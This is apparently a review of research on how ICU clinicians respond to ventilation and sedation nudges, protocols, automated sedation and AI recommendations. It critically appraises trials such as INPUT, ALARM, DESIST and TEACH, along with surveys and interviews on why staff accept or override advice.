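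The trial used a *stepped-wedge* design. All the ICUs began with usual care, and every three months two more, chosen at random, started one of the two order-form nudges. Each ICU added the therapists' nudge six months later. Some ICUs had a nudge while others were still waiting, which helps separate the nudge's effect from a general change in practice. This was especially useful between February 2021 and May 2023, when the pandemic was changing both the patients and the staff's experience with ventilators.

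*Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation* (Kerlin, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 4,412 patients. The main outcome was the share of the first 72 hours of ventilation that a patient spent on low tidal volumes. Adjusted estimates ranged from 47.1% to 57.8% across the study groups, with no significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons. The result doesn't prove that nudges are useless, because a real gap of ten percentage points would matter. But it does mean that a simple before-and-after improvement at one hospital is weak evidence that the same change will work elsewhere.

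The PAIR Center's *Implementing Nudges to Promote Utilization of Low Tidal Volume Ventilation (INPUT) Study*, a summary by the group that ran the trial, reports adherence of 45.7% before the nudges and 47.1% to 57.8% after them. These figures are not directly comparable because the first is an unadjusted median and the others are adjusted estimates. The summary emphasizes that the nudges did not reliably increase adherence.

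Results varied between ICUs, and staff interviews suggested two possible reasons. Experienced clinicians may have relied on their own habits, while newer ones made more use of the order form. Units where physicians and therapists worked closely together may also have found it easier to turn an order into a ventilator setting. This step from order to setting may also help explain why a default seemed to work in Bristol but had no clear effect in Pennsylvania. The Bristol default was on the ventilator, so the patient received the recommended setting unless someone changed it. In INPUT, the Pennsylvania study, the default was on an order form, and a therapist still had to set the machine.

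The reasons that clinicians typed into INPUT's boxes could be as useful as the adherence rate. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes how researchers analysed clinicians' written comments to find out why a trial of reminders to reduce diabetes drugs in older adults had not changed prescribing. Such comments can distinguish disagreement with the advice from bad timing or missing information, but only if clinicians write more than the minimum needed to close the box.

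The ALARM trial in Vienna combined an alert with feedback on each unit's performance. Burger-Klepp, Maleczek and colleagues studied 472 patients at risk of ARDS in six ICUs (*Using a clinical decision support system to reduce excess driving pressure*, 2025). An alert appeared at the foot of the patient record when the median driving pressure over four hours exceeded 14 mbar (about 14 cmH2O) and the patient's blood gases met further conditions. Physicians and head nurses also received regular reports that ranked their ICU against the others, which were not named, and the researchers gave talks on reducing driving pressure.

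The trial was not randomised. The first 230 patients came before the alert and the other 242 came after it, with a gap of nearly 16 months between the two groups because of the pandemic. The published end date for the first phase also appears to be earlier than its start date.

The researchers measured how far driving pressure rose above 14.9 mbar, counted lower readings as zero and averaged the result over time. When patients were breathing with the ventilator's help, this average fell from 0.28 to 0.14 mbar. That is equivalent to one hour less each day at about 3 mbar above the limit. When the ventilator controlled every breath, the average was 0.37 mbar before and 0.32 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pressures in controlled modes already averaged 12 mbar, so many patients would not have triggered an alert. Burger-Klepp and colleagues add that pressure is usually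 easier to reduce in patients who are breathing for themselves, because they can often make up for the lost support.

More patients died within 28 days in the second phase (18%, compared with 11%). The researchers think the alert is unlikely to be the cause, because more patients in that phase had entered the ICU with breathing problems and the difference in deaths was no longer significant after adjustment for severity of illness. Their explanation is plausible, but a change in the patients could also have affected driving pressure. The study design is too weak to show either that the programme harmed patients or that the alert itself reduced their driving pressure. The second phase lasted about eight months, and its averages do not show whether the effect grew or faded.

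A trial called ADHERE-LPV is testing an order form that addresses the problem of height. The University of Minnesota's registry entry describes ten hospitals, some randomised to the new order for nine months and the rest to the existing one. *Improving Lung-Protective Ventilation*, the university's updated listing from September 2026, describes a form that calculates predicted body weight automatically, prompts staff to measure the patient if no height is recorded, and offers a simpler choice of ventilator modes.

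The trial was still recruiting then, with a target of 1,500 patients, and its researchers expected to finish by the end of the year. They will measure how long patients spend on low tidal volumes and how often they receive larger ones. Comparing hospitals over the same months should make the results easier to interpret than those of the New York or Vienna studies, though ten hospitals is a small number to randomise. All ten will have the new order after nine months, so the randomised comparison cannot show whether any improvement lasts longer than that.

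## How staff respond to sedation protocols and automated sedation

A sedative infusion needs attention all day, whereas a ventilator setting can stay the same for hours. The care team agrees on a target depth of sedation, and the bedside nurse scores the patient's sedation every few hours and adjusts the dose to stay near the target. On most days, the nurse should also try stopping the drug, which is called a spontaneous awakening trial. Many hospitals follow this with a spontaneous breathing trial, because heavy sedation alone may cause a patient to fail it.

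Grissom, Holubkov and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of coordinated spontaneous awakening and breathing trials*, set out the steps for 12 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. From the patient's second day on the ventilator, the nurse checks for reasons not to stop the sedative and painkilling infusions. If there are none, the nurse stops them all and watches how the patient copes. If the patient does badly, the nurse can restart the drugs at half the previous dose and adjust them until the patient is calm or slightly drowsy. If the patient copes, the respiratory therapist cuts the ventilator's support to a low level, and the team usually decides after 30 to 120 minutes whether to remove the breathing tube.

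### Why lighter sedation costs the nurse more

Leaving the sedative infusion running will probably keep the patient quiet for the next hour. A nurse who stops it has to stay close by, and the patient may wake frightened and pull at the breathing tube. If the patient does badly, the nurse has to restart the drugs and settle the patient again, and the team is no closer to removing the tube.

In *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of ICU nurses regarding daily sedation interruption*, a survey of 343 nurses, the most common obstacles to daily interruption were patients pulling out tubes (71.4%) and agitation (70.8%). Some nurses (38.5%) said workload was a reason to increase sedation. In a Belgian survey, *Current practices and barriers impairing physicians' and nurses' adherence to analgo-sedation recommendations*, nurses were more likely than physicians to worry about patients removing their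 own tubes and about traumatic memories, and 57% of respondents would not want daily interruption if they were the patient.

The benefits of lighter sedation, such as an earlier end to ventilation, may come days later, when another nurse is on duty, but if a patient pulls out a tube, it happens on the shift of the nurse who lowered the dose. Nurses could therefore accept recommendations to reduce the infusion much less often than equally good recommendations to leave it unchanged.

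Nurses may also hesitate to raise a drug's dose. *The experiences of bedside nurses delivering an intensive care sedation study* reports interviews from A2B, a trial of a class of sedatives that includes dexmedetomidine. Some staff were reluctant to raise the dose because they feared a slow heart rate or low blood pressure and were used to other drugs. Only ten of the 69 people interviewed were bedside nurses, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common this reluctance was.

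### The wake-up-and-breathe protocol in practice

Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care*, studied the paired awakening and breathing trials in three medical ICUs in the eastern United States. They watched staff for 47 hours, interviewed ten nurses and seven respiratory therapists, and held four group sessions with 11 participants. They never saw anyone carry out the protocol as the medical literature describes it. Staff often did not do the awakening trial, or did it after the breathing trial had started.

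Few staff seemed to object to the protocol itself. More often, they were unsure how to apply it to a particular patient. The written criteria excluded patients for reasons as vague as "hemodynamic instability" (unstable blood pressure or circulation). A therapist who saw a fast heart rate might not know that it was normal for that patient, and an inexperienced nurse might not know whether the ventilator settings were low enough for a trial. Many preferred to ask the physician during morning rounds, but by then the best time for the trials had usually passed.

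Staff also disagreed about what stopping sedation meant. Some nurses left a little sedation running to keep the patient comfortable and thought this still followed the protocol. Others thought a breathing trial under fentanyl, a strong opioid, was not a fair test. One nurse had been taught differently: "I was always told sedation isn't a pain medication and fentanyl isn't sedation." That nurse could stop the sedative propofol, leave the fentanyl running, and record the awakening trial as completed, believing that it was.

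Nurses had almost no time for any of these questions. They started at 7:00 and spent about half an hour on the handover, and rounds began at about 9:00. The awakening trial took half an hour and the breathing trial an hour, so a nurse had to begin at 7:30 to finish both before rounds. During that time, each nurse also had to assess two patients and give them their medicines.

The therapists had even less time in the morning. One or two covered a unit of 16 to 20 patients and spent at least ten minutes on each before rounds. A therapist alone with 16 patients would need at least 160 minutes, but had only about 120 between the handover and rounds. Some therapists started with the patients most likely to come off the ventilator, while others worked from bed one onwards, so nurses could not predict when a therapist would arrive. They did not want to wake a patient who might then wait an hour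 in distress. Some therapists stopped waiting for the nurse and began breathing trials on sedated patients.

Yildirim and colleagues compare this behavior to procrastination. Busy staff did the tasks they were certain about, such as giving medicines, and did not get to the uncertain one until the afternoon or the next day, although nobody had decided against it.

The observations are strong evidence that coordination often failed, but weaker evidence of what staff privately thought of the protocol. The researchers recruited participants through colleagues at the hospitals and by word of mouth, and people who disliked the protocol may have been less willing to volunteer or to say so. Earlier surveys cited by Yildirim and colleagues did find disagreement, including a belief that resting patients heal better. Uncertainty and reluctance can also combine, because a nurse who dreads the awakening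 trial can cite a vague exclusion as an acceptable reason to skip it.

### How often staff carry out awakening trials

Measured adherence varies widely. Grissom and colleagues cite published rates of 54 to 96% for awakening trials and 29 to 97% for breathing trials, while Yildirim and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than half of eligible patients received them. In the survey of 343 nurses, 84.5% said their department had a sedation programme, but only 45% said they often or always interrupted sedation.

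Some of the variation comes from what each study counts. *Effects of increasing compliance with minimal sedation on duration of mechanical ventilation* reports an audit in Toronto in which 80.4% of patients met the standard (95% confidence interval 66.9 to 90.2%). The interval implies that the audit covered only about 50 patients. The figure also includes patients who received single doses of sedative instead of a continuous infusion, so their nurses had no infusion to interrupt.

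Measured adherence depends just as much on which days count as eligible. Suppose nurses record a reason against an awakening trial on 40 of 100 patient-days and carry one out on 45 of the other 60. Adherence is 75% of eligible days but only 45% of all days. If nurses were really postponing the trial on some of the 40 excluded days, the 75% figure overstates adherence.

In the units that Yildirim and colleagues visited, the electronic record made this kind of error. It prompted staff for the trials at about 9:00 and gave them two hours to respond. Staff who wanted to wait often entered a contraindication, and the system then did not count a breathing trial done later that day. It also marked some successful awakening trials as failures to comply. Staff had to record when they started and stopped each interruption, but a patient who did well never went back on the drug, so there was no stop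 to enter. The opposite error was also possible, as with the nurse who did not count fentanyl as a sedative.

Adherence can improve with enough attention. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reported that awakening trials rose from 30% to about 70% and breathing trials from 55% to 65% during a programme run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Every unit had a nurse, a therapist and a physician responsible for promoting the change. If the two starting figures cover similar patients, many breathing trials began without an awakening trial first, a pattern that Yildirim and colleagues later observed.

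### Prompts and remote support

Grissom and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of an electronic dashboard that showed patients' sedation depth and readiness for a breathing trial, combined with text messages to nurses and therapists. Time on the ventilator fell by 2.2 days and ICU stays by 2.7 days. Yildirim and colleagues discuss what appears to be the same study and note that the rate of awakening and breathing trials did not change. It is therefore doubtful that the prompts shortened stays, unless they led staff to hold the same number of trials at better times.

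Grissom and colleagues designed a larger test, TEACH, in the hospital system that ran the ARDS alert. Six hospitals give staff feedback through their supervisors. In another six, a remote team of nurses, therapists and physicians also looks for eligible patients each day, contacts the bedside staff if nobody has recorded a trial, and helps them carry one out. TEACH could include up to 9,900 patients but has not yet reported results. The remote team could answer the eligibility questions that held staff back in the field study, whereas a text message probably would not.

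More frequent breathing trials may not get more patients off the ventilator. In *The impact of an intensive care telemedicine program on weaning*, an analysis of a German trial, remote ward rounds were associated with breathing trials on a larger share of days, but the overall rate of successful weaning did not change. BEST-ICU, described in the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Behavioral Economic and Staffing Strategies to Increase Adoption of the ABCDEF Bundle*, is comparing a real-time dashboard with a nurse who helps colleagues deliver a bundle of care that includes sedation interruption.

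### A bedside warning of deep sedation

The best randomised evidence on a computerised sedation prompt comes from DESIST, a trial in eight Scottish ICUs. In *A cluster randomised trial of staff education, regular sedation-analgesia quality feedback*, Walsh, Kydonaki and colleagues tested three ways of improving sedation. All eight units received online training. Four also received a report on their sedation quality every two months, and four received a bedside monitor, including two that also received the reports.

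The monitor picks up electrical activity in the muscles of the forehead and shows it as a colour: red for low arousal, amber for intermediate and green for higher. The researchers asked nurses to review the patient and reduce the sedative when the monitor showed red, but the nurses chose the dose. Each unit collected data for 45 weeks before the changes and 45 weeks after. There were 881 patients in the first period and 591 in the second.

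At the end of each 12-hour shift, staff recorded whether the patient had been free of excessive sedation, agitation, poor relaxation and poor coordination with the ventilator. Before the changes, 56.1% of shifts met all four conditions. With the monitor, the odds of meeting them were 1.44 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.95), mainly because fewer patients were too deeply sedated or poorly coordinated with the ventilator.

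The monitor also increased the risk of the adverse events that nurses worry about, such as patients pulling out a tube or injuring themselves or a member of staff. Patients in units with the monitor were 1.91 times as likely to have such an event (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 3.58). Walsh and colleagues suggest that this was because patients spent less time deeply sedated.

They conclude that combining the monitor with training would improve sedation without more adverse events. Their model predicts that the share of shifts with good sedation would rise from 61.6% to 72.3% for an average patient, with the monitor accounting for about eight points of the rise. Their conclusion about safety relies on training having cut the risk of adverse events to 0.56 times its earlier level, which almost cancels the monitor's 1.91-fold increase (0.56 × 1.91 = 1.07). But every unit received the training,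 so the estimate of its effect compares the periods before and after it. The evidence that the monitor raised the risk is sounder because it comes from comparing randomised groups.

The improvement in sedation is also less certain than it looks. The staff who judged whether a patient was too deeply sedated knew whether their unit had the monitor, and they may have rated a patient as better sedated because the monitor had shown green all afternoon. Neither average drug use nor time on the ventilator differed. GE Healthcare, which developed the monitor with Edinburgh University, helped fund the trial and employed two of its authors, though Walsh and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the analysis.

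The signal often stayed red for long periods. The first reading was red in 59% of patients, and the display was then red for a median of 35% of the monitored time. The median time to the first green reading was nine hours. These figures do not measure how often nurses ignored recommendations, because a patient may also show red while asleep, undisturbed or in a coma, and a nurse may have reduced the dose without changing the colour. DESIST did not count how often nurses changed the dose after a red reading.

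A monitor with its readings hidden from staff would have helped to show how much nurses responded. Kaila, Everingham and colleagues (2015) had connected one to patients in the control group of a smaller study of the same device, *A randomized controlled proof-of-concept trial of early sedation management*.

Interviews and observations in the Scottish units showed that many nurses found the monitor a useful reminder, while others doubted its readings, disliked having it at the bedside and did not change what they did. Staff responded less well to the two-monthly reports, which they understood poorly and sometimes refused to believe when the results were bad. Sedation quality did not improve with the reports (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.00). Each report covered two months, so nurses could not use it to decide how to treat an individual patient.

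### Sedation that adjusts itself

Closed-loop sedation takes the hourly dosing decision away from the nurse. Le Guen, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Automated sedation outperforms manual administration of propofol and remifentanil*, tested a system guided by the bispectral index, a number calculated from the brain's electrical activity that falls as sedation deepens. The controller corrects small deviations from a target value by changing only remifentanil, an opioid, and large ones by also changing propofol.

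The researchers randomised 31 patients with multiorgan failure after major surgery in a Paris ICU and analysed 29, because recording equipment failed for one patient in each group. Both groups had a target index value of 40 to 60. This is deep sedation, which the patients' doctors considered medically necessary, so the trial did not test the light sedation that guidelines favour for most patients. Nurses in the manual group followed a written procedure that used the same index, signs of pain, and changes in heart rate and blood pressure.

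| Median for each group, except where stated | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range | 77% | 36% |
| Time too deeply sedated | 22% | 47% |
| Propofol used (mg/kg per hour) | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Propofol changes per hour | 31 | 2 |
| Remifentanil changes per hour | 40 | 1 |
| Highest remifentanil target (ng/mL, mean) | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Clinical sedation score (Ramsay scale) | 5 | 5 |

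The controller was clearly better at keeping the index in range, which was both its only purpose and the trial's main outcome. The nurses' clinical scores and time on the ventilator did not differ between the groups. Patients on automated control received half as much propofol overall, but their peak remifentanil targets were about six times as high. Some of the researchers and the hospital that coordinated the trial held patents on the system.

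A nurse cannot approve every change an automated sedation system makes, because at 71 changes an hour there would be nearly 1,300 over the typical 18 hours of automated sedation. Supervising the system instead means watching the patient and the trend, and recognizing when the sensor is wrong. One patient in the automated group began to shiver, and the muscle activity pushed the sensor reading to about 70. The controller treats such a rise as a sign that the patient is waking up and needs more drug. The reading recovered only after the patient received a muscle relaxant, which the controller could not give.

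Clinicians could override the system temporarily or permanently, but Le Guen and colleagues do not report how often they did. The length of each session does not indicate this either, because the attending physician decided when to end sedation and the protocol limited propofol to 48 hours to avoid a dangerous reaction that long infusions can cause.

Squara, Chazot and colleagues later used the same type of system in 19 patients after heart surgery (*Behavior of a dual closed-loop controller of propofol and remifentanil*, 2020). Their study had no control group, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Postoperative Sedation After Cardiac Surgery* lists it as terminated.

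### AI recommendations without bedside users

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often bedside staff follow an AI system's sedation recommendations. Researchers have built such systems for almost ten years but have tested them on the records of past patients, whose nurses and doctors never saw the advice.

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) describes an early model that recommends a sedative dose and a level of ventilator support. Later models added morphine, fentanyl or dexmedetomidine. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, credits one of them with "optimal sedation in 99.5% of ICU stays" and another with a significant reduction in delirium. Both results are estimates of what would have happened if staff had followed the model, not outcomes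 observed in patients.

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) present the largest model so far in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*. They used 47,144 ICU stays, keeping a fifth for testing. Every hour, the model suggests doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine based on the patient's vital signs, blood tests, pain and sedation scores, and a summary of the stay so far. Training penalizes the model for straying far from the doses clinicians gave, since the records contain little evidence about doses nobody tried.

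Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two versions, one only to reduce pain and the other also to prevent death up to 30 days after discharge. For the second, they counted a death as ten times worse than maximum pain throughout the stay. They then measured how closely each version agreed with the recorded treatment. For each drug and hour, they divided the difference between the recorded and suggested doses by the highest dose on record for that drug. Agreement is 1 minus the average of these values.

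The agreement score can be high even when the model's suggestion differs seriously from the treatment given. Suppose a patient receives propofol at 1 mg/kg an hour, the model suggests 3, and the highest recorded dose is 4. The difference for propofol is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. If the patient receives none of the other three drugs and the model suggests none, the average difference across the four drugs is 0.125 and agreement is 0.875, even though the model suggests three times the propofol dose given.

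Patients whose treatment was closer to the pain-only version were slightly more likely to die (correlation 0.119), while those whose treatment was closer to the other version were less likely to die (−0.316). The two versions learned from the same records and differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses. These opposite correlations are a good reason not to treat agreement with a model as a measure of good care, but they do not show that following either version would change survival, because sicker patients receive different doses anyway.

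The goals of these models also leave out much of what matters to a nurse. Romero-Hernández and Camara write that earlier models were designed to keep vital signs stable, maintain good ventilation or reduce pain. None of these goals includes the extra hour a nurse spends beside a restless patient, so a model could recommend lighter sedation at the busiest point of a shift.

Even simple rule-based advice on sedative doses has had little user testing. In *Usability and Quality of UCISAB, a Clinical Decision Support System*, Castillo-Suárez, Mena and colleagues (2026) say they know of no earlier formal usability evaluation of a tool for starting, adjusting and weaning sedative infusions in adult ICUs. Their program suggests a dose based on the target sedation score and the patient's pain score, and a schedule for reducing opioids. They asked 31 physicians at two Colombian hospitals to try it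 on two simulated patients. Afterwards, 93.5% said they would apply its recommendations, although the physicians rated its usability a mediocre 66 out of 100. Twenty-two of the 31 worked at the clinic of the university that developed the program, and no nurses took part.

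## Reasons clinicians give in interviews and surveys

Logs and trial records show how often staff left a setting unchanged but rarely why, so researchers have to ask them. The most useful study of ventilation took place at Intermountain Healthcare, where clinicians had worked with computerised ventilator protocols for months and records showed how much each hospital used them.

### Three ICUs with the same protocols

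*Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation* (Knighton, Kean and colleagues, 2020) begins with records of 2,911 stays by ventilated patients in 17 ICUs, ending in October 2017. Staff used at least one of the system's four protocols in 28% of stays. This figure counts any stay in which staff ran the software, regardless of how many of its instructions they followed. Use ranged from 6% at one hospital, which had 984 stays (a third of the total), to 91% at another, which had only 65.

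The researchers then interviewed 14 physicians, 21 respiratory therapists and 12 nurses in three of the ICUs, one each with high, moderate and low adherence. The reasons come from the 35 physicians and therapists, who ran the ventilators. The nurses could say little about the protocols because they mainly coordinated sedation with the other two groups.

Clinicians in all three ICUs saw the protocols as an order from the top of the organisation. Those in the low- and moderate-adherence units resented having had no part in choosing or developing them. "We've never been asked. We've never been surveyed," said a physician in the low-adherence unit. Staff in the high-adherence unit did not raise this complaint despite being under the same order, so the order alone cannot explain the difference between the units.

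The respiratory therapists' position differed more clearly. In the low-adherence unit, physicians had come to let experienced therapists adjust ventilators as they saw fit, sometimes without an order. This saved the physicians time and gave the therapists independence they stood to lose under the protocols. Some therapists openly opposed the system and influenced their colleagues.

In the high-adherence unit, therapists said the protocols made them more confident in giving lung-protective ventilation. One physician there, who had worked at a hospital where physicians had to manage every ventilator change, was glad to leave the changes to therapists. The same software seems to have given therapists more freedom in this unit and less in the other.

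Therapists in the low-adherence unit also described patients who fought the ventilator when given small breaths. One worried that the patient's straining was harmful: "I see more lung injury occurring." When a patient did not improve, staff there tended to go back to methods they had used before, such as an "open lung" strategy, which uses higher pressures to keep the lung from collapsing.

Knighton, Kean and colleagues attribute this objection at least partly to a misunderstanding of how PEEP works in lung-protective ventilation. They may be right, but they did not check the patients' records, so they cannot show whether more patients fought the ventilator in that unit than elsewhere. Some patients in the high-adherence unit presumably struggled with small breaths too, but staff there may have changed the sedation or another setting, and so not seen it as a reason to abandon the protocol.

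The three units differed in many other ways, and local managers suggested whom to interview. The interviewers worked for the organisation that had introduced the protocols, which may have made some staff more guarded. The comparison is good evidence of what clinicians objected to but weaker evidence of which objections lowered use.

### How little of the evidence comes from users

Murali and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of ventilation decisions published up to March 2023. None examined how clinicians made decisions while using a decision support system, and none mapped the steps of ventilator care that such a system would have to fit into. Most of the research was about weaning without computer advice.

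The review has a long table of barriers to using these systems, but the barriers come from only four publications. One is the Intermountain study. Another tested Extubation Advisor, a web-based tool that helps staff decide when to remove a breathing tube. In the third, published in 2000, Morris and Hudson describe how to develop computerised protocols. The fourth reviews care bundles, which are sets of treatments rather than software.

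The table also mixes reasons that clinicians gave with other people's explanations of their behavior. For example, users worried that an extubation tool would not treat each patient individually, whereas "hubris" among clinicians defending their autonomy is an explanation from the 2000 account. Few clinicians would give hubris as their own reason for declining advice, and an advocate of protocols may be too ready to see it in others.

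Several studies since that review have asked clinicians about AI advice, mostly using written cases or mock-up screens. They add detail about the kinds of objection clinicians raise, but provide less evidence of how often each one stops clinicians from acting on the advice.

### The patient in the bed

Clinicians often say they have, or could get at the bedside, information that the software lacks, as many did in the sepsis think-aloud study. Murali and colleagues describe similar habits in ventilator weaning, where nurses rely partly on having watched the same patient for hours and physicians partly on intuition. In one study they cite, some physicians deciding whether to remove a breathing tube considered the patient's mental state or the amount of mucus in the airway, neither of which a ventilator measures.

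In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (2024), Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues interviewed five ICU doctors and three nurses at London hospitals (the abstract gives a total of nine). Some worked through the record of a 45-year-old woman with sepsis and compared their plans with the AI Clinician's recommended doses at four, seven and ten hours. At seven hours, the model recommended nearly twice as much fluid as she had received and about a third as much vasopressor.

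A junior nurse objected to the fluid because the patient was producing very little urine and might become overloaded. A senior nurse was willing to start the recommended treatment but would have watched the urine output closely. Urine output was among the data in the case, so the nurses did not necessarily have information that the model lacked. They may have given the same measurement more weight.

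The senior nurse also could not see why the model still recommended a small dose of vasopressor after the patient had reached her blood pressure target. If the advice is only a dose, the nurse cannot tell whether the model is using a different target or there is some other reason to continue the drug.

A clinician may also accept a rule in general but consider a particular patient an exception. A therapist in the moderate-adherence Intermountain unit described a patient with a PEEP of 20 cmH2O. Under the protocol, staff might have to lower it to 18, then lower it again two hours later. The therapist thought this was too fast, having lowered PEEP at that pace before and "seen bad things happen". Another therapist, in the low-adherence unit, found the protocol too slow when a patient with ARDS deteriorated quickly, and said that following it left staff "four hours behind the eight-ball".

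Both therapists objected to the protocol's pace, but they disagreed about whether it should be faster or slower. Therapists in these two units were also unsure when they were allowed to depart from an instruction. This could lead them to follow advice they thought was wrong for a patient, or to avoid the protocol so they would not have to justify rejecting its instructions.

### Disputed goals and missing proof

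Some disagreements are about the goal of treatment rather than the individual patient. In the low-adherence Intermountain unit, physicians and therapists thought lung-protective ventilation could start at tidal volumes above the system's limit of 6.5 mL/kg. A clinician with that view would not follow an instruction to go lower just because the measurements were better.

Clinicians can also agree with the goal of a recommendation but depart from it at a colleague's request. *The association between resource availability and knowledge, attitudes, and practice* (2026) reports a nationwide survey of ICU directors. In the survey, 95% agreed that low tidal volumes improve survival in ARDS, but 37% said it was hard to keep volumes low when other team members asked for changes to treat high carbon dioxide and acidity. An override in such a unit might be a compromise between two people, and the person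 who entered it might not be the one who objected.

Some of the resistance may also come from misunderstanding. In the same survey, 81% of directors agreed with the false statement that clinicians set the plateau pressure during low tidal volume ventilation. Plateau pressure results from the size of the breath and the stiffness of the lungs, so someone who thinks clinicians set it could easily misread advice to reduce tidal volume because plateau pressure is high.

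The content of the advice may matter more than the type of clinician who receives it. *Potential acceptability of a pediatric ventilator management computer protocol* reports a survey of 122 pediatric intensive care physicians, who accepted 80% of the protocol's recommendations in written cases. Acceptance did not vary with the physicians' characteristics, but it varied with the ventilator mode, from 75% in pressure control to 83% in high-frequency oscillation, and with the setting the protocol recommended changing.

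Clinicians often object that AI in particular is unproven. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) reports an international survey from the first half of 2023. Of 510 respondents, 64.9% were sceptical of AI decision support because there were too few validation studies, and 59.8% because the results might be inaccurate. The two trials of Beacon lend some support to the concern about validation, since neither showed that patients came off the ventilator sooner.

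An even larger share, 77.3%, were sceptical because earlier digital tools had disappointed them. A good trial of a new system might not change their minds, because their doubts come from other software. Only 13.3% of respondents said they had ever encountered a decision support system, while 68.2% said they had encountered closed-loop ventilation. Most were therefore judging AI advice by its reputation or by their experience with other technology.

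### Data that look wrong

Clinicians may distrust a recommendation because they distrust the data behind it. Staff in the New York study of ventilator orders distrusted the figures for patients' heights. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from ICUs, and interviewed 11. An emergency physician told them, "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs." Others said they would trust a recommendation more if they knew who had entered the information.

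Designers of IntelliLung, an EU-funded ventilator system, have tried to address this in its on-screen display. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues showed a mock-up to four physicians and four nurses at a German university hospital (*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, 2026). It displayed a traffic light beside each recommendation to indicate the system's certainty, and a warning if an input was highly unusual.

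Both groups liked the warning. The nurses wanted to see the exact value that had triggered it and to correct mistakes themselves, while the physicians wanted a list showing when staff had taken each measurement, so that they could decide whether it was out of date. They also suggested calling the warning an "input warning", because a very high carbon dioxide reading can be unusual but correct. A patient with such a reading may be the one who most needs a change of settings.

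### Time, and who can act

About every two hours, therapists using the Intermountain protocols entered a ventilator assessment, opened another page to get the instructions, and accepted or rejected each one. They had to choose a reason from a menu for every rejection. Therapists in the low-adherence unit said this took too long, especially when they had to reject the same instruction at successive checks.

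Physicians in all three units said the protocols saved them time because they could place one order instead of approving each change. Therapists in the low- and moderate-adherence units thought their own documentation had increased. Averaging the two groups' opinions would hide that the therapists did the extra work while the physicians got much of the benefit.

How often staff have to do a task may matter as much as how long it takes. Murali and colleagues report that Extubation Advisor fit into staff's work partly because data entry took about ten minutes. That is reasonable for a decision as important as removing a breathing tube, which a team might consider once a day. A two-minute task repeated at each of 12 ventilator checks would take more of the therapist's day, 24 minutes in total.

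At Emory, a nurse warned that if designers "make me click more, people will avoid it". Among the 22 survey respondents who had used AI at work, fewer complained of disruption (seven) than of insufficient training (12) or a lack of trust (12). The ranking is uncertain with so few respondents.

Extra steps are a bigger obstacle when the person receiving the advice needs someone else's permission to act on it. Nurses in Italy usually propose weaning and wait for a physician to authorise it, according to a study that Murali and colleagues cite. The London hospitals allow only experienced nurses to adjust vasopressors, and only within a prescribed range.

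Murali and colleagues also describe a survey about delays in removing breathing tubes. Staff carried out most spontaneous breathing trials overnight, and an average of three to six hours passed before anyone decided whether to remove the tube. Reasons for the delay included leaving the decision to the day team and waiting for a senior clinician. Staff would therefore probably not act within two hours on advice given at 4 a.m. to remove a tube, even if they all agreed with it.

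### Who answers for the result

Clinicians expect to take the blame if they follow bad advice. In *The Wild West of Medicine*, an interview study that was not specific to intensive care, almost all participants agreed that the clinician using an AI device has ultimate responsibility for the patient's outcome. They were less sure who should check that the device keeps working well. In Theilen and colleagues' survey, only 41.6% of respondents felt that responsibilities and liabilities were clear.

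Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, again not specifically about intensive care. The clinicians largely relied on institutions to make sure AI tools were trustworthy, but reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertain or mistaken outputs. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on a result, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

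Responsibility may also lead clinicians to follow advice. According to Murali and colleagues, nurses who adjust a ventilator outside a written protocol have to be able to justify it, so following the protocol may be safer for the nurse. In an American survey they cite, clinicians thought that less fear of reprimand for a failed extubation would reduce delays. A recommendation to remove the tube might reassure a clinician who fears reprimand, but only if the hospital would accept it as a justification when the patient later needed the tube again.

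In the London interviews, a doctor in the first year after medical school said they would follow the AI at night only if its advice was sensible and matched their own view, and would otherwise ask a colleague for a second opinion. If a doctor follows advice only when it matches an existing plan, the advice cannot directly improve that plan, though a disagreement might prompt the doctor to call someone more experienced.

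### What people say and what they do

Clinicians may be wrong about their own behavior. Staff in all three Intermountain units said they normally started patients on tidal volumes of 6.5 mL/kg or less and that physicians consistently ordered the protocols for everyone on a ventilator. Records from across the organization showed that patients started on low volumes in 42% of stays and that clinicians used the protocols at all in 28%.

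The interviews took place well after the period those records covered, and managers had kept promoting the protocols, so practice may have improved. The Star group's *Mechanical ventilation multicentre snapshot audit and survey* avoided that problem by collecting opinions and ventilator data at the same time. Of 23 senior staff who responded in seven ICUs, 91% thought all patients should receive lung-protective ventilation. Patients whose ventilators controlled their breathing received tidal volumes at or below 6.5 mL/kg for 63% of the time, ranging from 0 to 92% between units. There were only 18 such patients, but those in at least one unit never received the treatment that most of the senior staff surveyed favoured.

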